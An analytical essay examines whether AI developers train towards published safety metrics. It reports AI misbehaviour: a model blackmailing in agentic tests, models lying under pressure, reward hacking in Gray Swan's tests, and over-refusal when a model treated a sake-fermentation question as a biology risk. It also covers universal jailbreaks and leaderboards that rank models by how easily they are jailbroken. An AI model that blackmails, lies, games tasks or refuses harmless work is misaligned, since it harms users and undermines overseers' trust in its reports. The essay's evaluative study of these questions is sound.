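System cards feed into Anthropic's risk reports, where the company uses all its evidence to argue that the chance of catastrophe is low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, examined the misalignment part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

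If weak capabilities keep the risk low, misalignment rates could stay at zero while the risk grows with each new model, which is a problem for anyone who relies on falling rates. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

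The review was fairly light, based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. A company's veto could be expected to make a review kinder, so the criticism deserves more weight than the agreement. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but judged several of the supporting claims weak.

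### Would Anthropic have done this without publishing?

While training Claude 4, Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment that found the blackmail problem and several others. Kutasov and colleagues say this made it clear that safety training had to improve. They trace the blackmail failure to a gap in that training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and so taught the model little about how to behave when it could use tools. Anthropic's explanation doesn't involve publicity, and the company had reason enough to fix the problem without it, because customers were about to give the model access to their email accounts.

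Anthropic's next steps support this explanation. By late 2025, training on examples that resembled the test had brought the published number to zero. Anthropic could have stopped there if it cared only about the number, but it changed its method because the held-out audits hadn't improved, and then published the results that cast doubt on its own earlier score. Greater capability probably doesn't explain the fall either, since capability wasn't reliably linked to behaviour in such scenarios.

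The blackmail result drew far more attention than most findings in AI safety, and Anthropic's team responded first by training on copies of that test. The same assessment found other problems, including greater vulnerability to jailbreaks, but none received as much news coverage. Anthropic now opens its public account of the work with the perfect score. Publicity plausibly helped decide which failure got the most work, even if the company would have tackled all of them eventually.

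These motives are hard to separate because each would have led to the same action. Figures that Anthropic tracks but has never published would help. If they improved as fast as the blackmail rate, publicity probably added little. Nobody outside the company has these figures, and outside testers use their own scenarios to measure the same models. The case is strong evidence that a misalignment score became a training target for a while, but only weakly supports the idea that publication was the cause.

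### xAI's limit on lying

A published limit seems to have had little effect on the dishonesty rate of xAI's Grok models on MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from ignorance. In each test, the model first answers a neutral question, to establish what it believes, and is then pressured to say something else. The dishonesty rate is the share of cases in which the model contradicts its own belief.

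In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) required this rate to be below 1 in 2 for a model to be deployed. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day, reported a rate of 0.43 for Grok 4. Three months later, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported 0.46 for the version of Grok 4.1 that answers directly and 0.49 for the one that reasons first.

One sign of targeting described earlier was scores bunched just inside a limit, and 0.49 is just under the limit of 0.5. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000), or 1.6 percentage points. If xAI had tested the same model on 1,000 new questions of the same kind, the model would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring 0.5 or more. Perhaps an earlier candidate failed and xAI adjusted it until it passed. xAI hasn't published the scores of rejected candidates, which would show whether this happened.

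xAI doesn't seem to have been working to reduce these scores, since they went up, and the rise from 0.43 to 0.49 is more than chance would normally produce. The company also published the limit together with a result that already met it, so the limit puts no pressure on xAI unless the next model is noticeably less honest. Three scores are also too few to call a cluster.

The limit was also an odd way for xAI to manage the risk of losing control of a model. A model can pass while lying under pressure 49% of the time. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That goes slightly too far, because people who supervise a model need honest answers from it. But MASK measures whether a model lies when someone pushes it to, not whether it deceives people in pursuit of its own goals.

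A limit like this could now carry legal weight in California, but xAI may since have changed the test. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from xAI, which now releases models as SpaceXAI, lists a benchmark called "MASK-Rectified". The name suggests that someone corrected the questions or the grading, and the new version may well be better. But the 2025 limit referred to the original, and scores on the two versions can't be compared until somebody runs the same model on both.

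## Independent safety rankings of models and companies

A developer cannot keep a poor score out of an independent ranking, though it can leave one out of its own model card. Independent evaluators can also give every company's model the same test, which makes the results easier to compare. Some rankings score models on how they behave in tests, while others grade companies on their policies, openness and treatment of staff.

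### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72.

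| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes the gap as more than a hundredfold. These figures imply a gap of at least 240-fold for Grok 4.5 and at least 50-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, since FAR.AI never found a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised the limit, so the size of the gap partly reflects how long FAR.AI looked.

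The order of the models is much more certain than the dollar amounts, which assume the attacker has FAR.AI's own tools. AI graders judged whether each attack had worked. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology and had a false alarm rate of up to 7.6%, depending on the field. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 0 and 63. The ranking shows how often safeguards fail, but not how much help an attacker would get, because the team didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate.

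Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it if no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets its model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that rival developers already use in their products, so a company that falls short can't blame an unsolved research problem. Unlike a ranking, the standard also lets every company pass. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it of their suppliers, which would penalise those that fail.

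A model can meet the standard and still be jailbroken. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a perfect result, to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, whose test leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because they cost more and take more skill. FAR.AI says the test sets a minimum standard.

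### Could a developer pass without improving?

FAR.AI's test is fairly hard to game. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million attacks, so a developer that blocked the 1,500 from July one by one would gain little against a new random sample. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, but it gave the companies an unredacted report before publication. This helps security, but it means a retest on the same 1,500 attacks would prove little.

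A cruder approach would work better, because the ranking has no penalty for refusing harmless requests. A model that declined every question about chemistry or biology would do very well in those fields, much like the medical model that declines every dose question. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast interview, Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, and it treated this as a risky biology question and passed him to a less capable model. Anthropic released Fable 5 before the leaderboard existed, so it can't have made the model this cautious to rank higher, but a rival that wanted to catch up quickly could copy the approach. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, another leaderboard for dangerous requests, also measures whether models still give helpful answers, and a similar column would improve FAR.AI's leaderboard.

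### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026 with 17 benchmarks. The benchmark that drew the most coverage measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

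Google did better on another of the 17 tests. Attackers using prompt injection took control of Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rates of any models, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two Google results are for different Gemini models, so they don't show that Google is good at one thing and bad at the other.

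Even a low cheating rate can lead to frequent cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for "very close to 0%", because agents get many chances to cheat each day. With 20 chances a day, a model that takes 4.1% of them would cheat on about 57% of days (1 − 0.959²⁰), and one that takes 0.8% would cheat on about 15%.

The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios, which makes it easier to target than FAR.AI's. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. The developer of such a model could reduce its rate to zero by training on that one situation, and nobody could tell from the rate whether the model had become more honest elsewhere. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, though their cheating may not have been concentrated in one scenario.

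Gray Swan has business ties to companies it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises the testing it sells to leading labs before they release their models. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It introduced 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and Nvidia's models still did badly, which is reassuring. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places for reward hacking. No evidence suggests that this affected the results, but it would be good for somebody else to repeat the test.

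### What low-ranked developers did next

Kolter told reporters that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", but it is too new for anyone to know whether it will. FAR.AI's leaderboard has been public for four months, and neither xAI nor Google appears to have responded publicly. Nobody has reported a fix or a retest of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies may have fixed some weaknesses without announcing it, since they had the details in advance.

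Testers' accounts of their private dealings with developers don't suggest that this happens reliably. Gleave told the podcast that when FAR.AI reports a severe universal jailbreak, one developer can reply that it is "not on our roadmap", while another treats the same kind of finding as its top priority. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google, which relies on the feedback buttons in its products, has said that a programme for reporting jailbreaks isn't the right solution because the fixes take long-term work across many disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want developers to open such programmes, dispute that the fixes take so long.

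Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in only one of the five fields, biology, where the expert-designed attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. xAI had released both models before the leaderboard appeared, so the improvement wasn't a response to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also holds up better in biology than in the other fields. Gleave attributes this pattern to companies' voluntary commitments, which focused on biology, and to dangerous biology questions being easier to tell apart from harmless ones. If the commitments made the difference, developers strengthen safeguards in the fields outsiders ask about but leave neighboring fields weak.

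Another security company's leaderboard suggests that xAI made more progress later. Grok 4.5 entered F5's leaderboard at the bottom, according to the company's August review, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). A later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third. F5 uses its own attacks, so Grok 4.7 might still fail FAR.AI's test. The timing also makes it harder to credit the rankings for the progress. Gleave estimates that safeguards take roughly a year of work before they are ready for use, and if that's right, xAI must have started well before either company ranked Grok 4.5.

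An older FAR.AI study makes a better comparison, because it covers several developers with the same publicity. In August 2025, FAR.AI measured how often leading models would try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and harmful ideas when asked to. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models and found that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had worsened. Publicity alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic acted, since Google had the same publicity.

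Government pressure has had clearer effects. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over a jailbreak related to cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a channel where anyone can report such jailbreaks and later publish them, but its channel for reports about chemical and biological weapons still requires a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the strength of outside pressure explains the difference between the two channels better than the severity of the risk does.

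Developers also fix faults that never reach a leaderboard. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch, but that the institute couldn't verify the final version. A public retest would have been useful then, though publicity had played no part in finding the fault or deciding to fix it.

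### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies as well as models. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators however they liked. The institute averaged these grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

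Six companies have been in every edition:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
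| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

In July 2026 Alibaba Cloud also received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The average for the six companies rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63 in the latest edition. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions, so part of this movement may not reflect changes at the companies. In 2026, for example, it added indicators for serious incidents and military use of AI.

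Letter grades also make small changes look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, from just above the 2.3 boundary to just below it. If one of the seven reviewers had marked the company a third of a grade lower in every domain, its score would have fallen by 0.04. The institute printed a C for OpenAI in its table and a C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

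xAI's fall of 0.52 is too big to dismiss in this way. But xAI also failed to return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, and its grades fell most for governance and for information sharing, where reviewers depend on what a company tells them. Its practices may have got worse, or it may have stopped describing them. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work.

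The institute's own policy goals are another complication. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can lose credit on this indicator for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it is no less careful with its own models.

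Four of the nine indicators in the index's current harms domain are sets of benchmark results. One is HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that includes HarmBench and the bias test BBQ. A developer that improves those scores could therefore get a better grade, but only slightly. If reviewers weighted everything equally, the four indicators would make up 4/9 of one domain out of six, or about 7% of the overall grade, so improving all four by a full letter would add 0.07 points. The reviewers were wary of the benchmarks, and one compared passing them to "basic functionality". The institute also uses Chatbot Arena to choose which companies to grade.

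### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower purpose. A Stanford-led team scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. One indicator is whether the company discloses what it pays the workers who label its data.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
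| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The team searched for public information itself |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | New indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring; first scores for Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI |

The rise in scores in 2024 is probably the best evidence that an AI ranking changed what companies did. While preparing their reports, companies disclosed information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been around 41, not far above the previous year's 37. A company might have planned to release some of this information anyway, but it is hard to think of another reason why so many would do so within the same few months and in answer to the same questions.

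The average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, but the drop doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed, because the team had replaced some indicators with more demanding ones and added companies that disclose little. The team still concludes that transparency got worse. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, came out in the middle. The team suggests that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead.

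That fits how the news covers rankings. Journalists will write about a company that failed, but few customers will switch companies because one scored 80 instead of 60. IBM's score shows that a very high score is possible, though it may be easier for IBM, which sells to businesses that want documentation and isn't competing to build the most capable model. If the suggestion is right, a ranking can get the worst companies to improve without having much effect on the rest. But embarrassment doesn't seem to have much effect on xAI, which finished last or nearly last in both indexes.

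### Cheap marks and expensive ones

Companies can earn some marks in the AI Safety Index by returning its survey, signing the EU's code of practice and publishing the instructions they give their models. Marks for outside audits, or for a promise to stop development if it becomes too dangerous, are much harder to earn. The grades roughly follow this pattern. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got between B− and B+ for information sharing, but between D and D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

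An earlier edition of the index criticised Anthropic and other companies for having no public whistleblowing policy, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum that joined in the criticism. OpenAI was then the only major company with one. Anthropic had published its own by the 2026 edition. The index's criticism may have prompted the change, but the public appeal was pushing for the same thing, and California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, took effect in January 2026.

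The policies are useful because employees can now see how to report a danger anonymously, but reviewers found them much weaker on what happens after a report comes in. Even the best companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints and on checking that the system works. Meta's policy got fair marks for quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

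A company can also improve its safety framework while weakening the main promise in it. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. In the same period, it dropped a commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and committed instead to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges. Reviewers still raised Anthropic's grade, presumably because the new framework is more detailed and provides for outside review. Those are real improvements, but the grade alone doesn't show that the central promise became weaker.

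The marks on the index that cost companies the most to earn include those for human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. None of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model that the institute assessed, and almost none had an independent audit of its safety tests.

Defenders of such rankings can point out that even easily earned marks are worth having. The transparency index measures whether companies publish answers, so a company that publishes one only for the score has still become more transparent. Once a policy is public, employees and journalists can hold the company to it, and California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework. The surveys also bring out facts that weren't public. In 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing had finished only after its staff had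 been using a model widely for a while. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, described the survey answers from five companies in the previous edition as a win for transparency, which seems fair.

The case that the index has improved more than disclosure rests mostly on Meta, whose grade rose from an F to a D+ over four editions. By 2026 Meta had expanded its internal and external testing and published a more detailed framework. The index may have contributed, but Meta had other reasons for these changes. As METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records, sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the first edition of the index. Legal deadlines in Europe and the United States followed, and Meta's AI leadership changed. Researchers who study hospital rankings can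 compare ranked hospitals with unranked ones, but the index grades nearly every frontier company, leaving no similar ungraded company to compare with Meta.

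## Published hallucination rates

A model hallucinates when it states a plausible falsehood as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that leaderboards encourage this. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A developer that trains for accuracy may therefore produce a model that guesses more, and readers of the leaderboard won't notice unless somebody also ranks models by how often they guess.

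Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has published hallucination rates since November 2025. By autumn 2026, the rates for leading models on its test ranged from 4% to about 69%.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. Some facts in the pretraining text, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in that text, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but developers also tune their models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for that answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team checked marked answers only as right or wrong. The team also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

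A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and takes away k points for a wrong answer. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

points. This is more than zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty, any guess with some chance of success pays. To make guessing pay only above a confidence of t, the tester sets k = t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, but by their own formula that penalty gives a threshold of two thirds.)

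Suppose a model knows 50 of 100 answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on all of those, it gets, on average, 10 more right and 40 wrong.

| What the model does when unsure | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Declines | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50 |

The guesser leads by 10 points on an accuracy leaderboard but trails by 30 if each error loses a point. A penalty of just over a quarter of a point per error would be enough to make declining to answer the better choice here.

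The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows how to maximise a score. Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers chasing benchmarks. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know what developers optimise for, but blaming the tests is also convenient for a company whose models guess a lot. An unpublished accuracy test would reward guessing just as much, although a public ranking gives managers more reason to care about the score.

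Kalai and colleagues don't think extra hallucination tests will solve the problem, because the many ordinary tests outweigh them. They want mainstream benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions.

### How AA-Omniscience counts answers

The rates come from a test called AA-Omniscience. Its first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no web search or other tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than a wrong answer. Another AI model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis replaced this version with a 3,000-question test, v1.1, in October 2026, and scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

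If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in those four groups, then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score uses the 1-point penalty from the example above, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is calculated without the correct answers, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers were false.

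In the launch results, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of 26%, but GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku only 16%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 39 right answers and 49 wrong ones, and Haiku about 16 right and 22 wrong. When they answered, both models were wrong somewhat more than half the time (56% for GPT-5, 58% for Haiku). Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it left many more questions unanswered.

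A very low rate can be a sign that a model knows almost nothing. In September 2026, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' board, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, much as answering "I have no comment" does well on one version of TruthfulQA. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would also have come fourth of 36 on the net score at launch, when only three models scored above zero.

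### The rates in autumn 2026

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. (Effort is a setting for how much computation a model may use on a task.) Artificial Analysis' October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. The Artificial Analysis results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

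These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 did not correctly answer about 1,000 of the 3,000 questions, so chance would typically move its hallucination rate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

The results page also gives the best net scores, which can be used to calculate those models' accuracy. If N is the net score and r is the hallucination rate as a fraction, accuracy is (N + 100r)/(1 + r). Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46, which limits how high its accuracy can be. The table includes Claude Fable 5.1 because the page gives its accuracy, from which its hallucination rate can be calculated.

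| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | about 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | at most about 48 | about 2 | at least about 50 |

The low rates come with more refusals and lower accuracy. Carbon gave about 12 fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 and about 7 fewer right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the customer. It clearly is for medicine doses, but somebody who checks every answer anyway may prefer Opus 5.5, which gives more right answers, whether from knowledge or guessing.

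The table also shows why a change in the hallucination rate is hard to interpret. Google released Carbon two weeks after Argon, and Carbon's rate was nearly three times Argon's. Carbon made two or three more errors per 100 questions but also gave at least ten more right answers, and its net score was the best of any model. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate and suggested that the lowest hallucination score could be a selling point, but Argon's hallucination rate was lower.

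### Who improved once the rate was public

| Developer | Models tested around the launch | Later models, same version of the test | Models on v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 81%; GPT-5.1: 51% | GPT-5.5: 86%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 92%; GPT-6 Astra: 51% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | – | Gemini 4 Argon: 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: about 49%; Claude Opus 4.5: 58% | – | Claude Fable 5.1: about 69%; Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
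| xAI | Grok 4: 64% | Grok 4.20: 17% | – |

The evidence that a company responded to the ranking is strongest for Google. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that the company's new model led on net score but had a hallucination rate no better than its predecessor's. Gemini 3.1 Pro then had a lower rate and almost the same accuracy, 55% against 56%, according to Artificial Analysis' figures from March 2026. By October the rate had fallen to 4%. This pattern is consistent with Google responding to the coverage.

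But Google doesn't appear to have said that the rate guided its training, and its advertising suggests a focus on other measures. According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, the launch material featured Artificial Analysis' overall index and a test of "unsupported claims". Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* adds that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in Google's internal tests. The public hallucination rate, however, was higher for Carbon than for Argon. The two measures presumably cover different behaviour, and Google seems to have been willing to release a model that did better on its internal measure but worse on the public one.

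OpenAI's rates moved up and down. The fall from 81% to 51% can't be a response to publication, because GPT-5.1 was already among the models that Jackson and colleagues tested for the launch. VentureBeat later listed GPT-5.1's 51% as the second-lowest rate in a comparison of leading models. The next models in the table had higher rates while the ranking was public. The 86% for GPT-5.5 comes from TokenFeed, a small AI news site, so it deserves some caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) itself reports 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy also rose by 4 points, so more refusals alone don't explain its lower rate.

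Kalai and colleagues' argument suggests that accuracy and guessing should rise together, and they did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Accuracy rose from 39% to 57%, and the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%. GPT-5.5 was less likely to abstain when it lacked the right answer, but it still gave fewer wrong answers overall, about 37 per 100 questions compared with 49 for GPT-5, because it answered more questions correctly.

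Anthropic's hallucination rates show no clear trend, but xAI's do, which is surprising because the company seems to respond little to other rankings. In April 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. A few months earlier, Grok 4.1 had scored worse than Grok 4 on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. Declining to answer a hard question and refusing to lie under pressure are evidently separate skills, and xAI may have worked on only one of them.

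### OpenAI's own hallucination rate

OpenAI also publishes a hallucination rate from an internal test, and its figure for GPT-6 Astra changed twice just after launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the changes using archived copies of the launch page. On the afternoon of 3 September, the page gave a rate of 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m., when most people could finally load it, the rate was 2%, and by the next evening it was back at 4.2%. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The temporary figures made Astra look better by comparison, with Sol's rate almost five times Astra's instead of about three times.

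OpenAI told Forlini that results on most tests vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and set-up, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate. That may be true, but a variation of a few points is as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that the system card gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. They also said that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions and that doing so helps their marketing. The return to the less flattering number is some evidence against deliberate polishing, though many readers will have seen only the 2% figure.

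The same model had two published hallucination rates, 4.2% and 51%. Artificial Analysis uses questions chosen to be hard and counts only those the model failed to get right. This could explain much of the difference, but nobody can check without more detail from OpenAI. Astra hallucinated much less than Sol on both tests, so a real improvement is more likely than one limited to a single test. Customers still can't tell from either number how often Astra will be wrong in ordinary use.

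### Five per cent of the overall index

Artificial Analysis is better known for its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the current version. Accuracy counts for 10%, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, counts for 5%. VentureBeat reports that each counted for 6.25% in an earlier version.

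The weight looks negligible, and GPT-6.2 Astra did come second on the index with its rate of 59%. But the two parts together still favour declining. In the example with 100 questions, the guesser has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 100%, since every answer it didn't get right was wrong. It earns

0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 6 index points

The model that declines earns

0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 index points

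Four points is a large difference at the top of this ranking. In late October, Carbon led with 59, followed by Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. The hallucination rate is a small component of the score, but it probably decided first place. If the weights were the same then as now, a rate of 50% instead of 11% would have lowered Carbon's score by about 2 points and put it behind Opus 5.5.

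OpenAI could also have gained 2.4 points on the index by bringing GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate from 59% down to Carbon's 11% with no loss of accuracy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the leading models all tie at 62 when Claude Fable 5.2 runs one step below its maximum setting. A developer that cared only about its place on the index would therefore have had good reason to train against guessing. The small weight only partly explains the high rate, unless lowering the rate would have had major drawbacks for OpenAI elsewhere.

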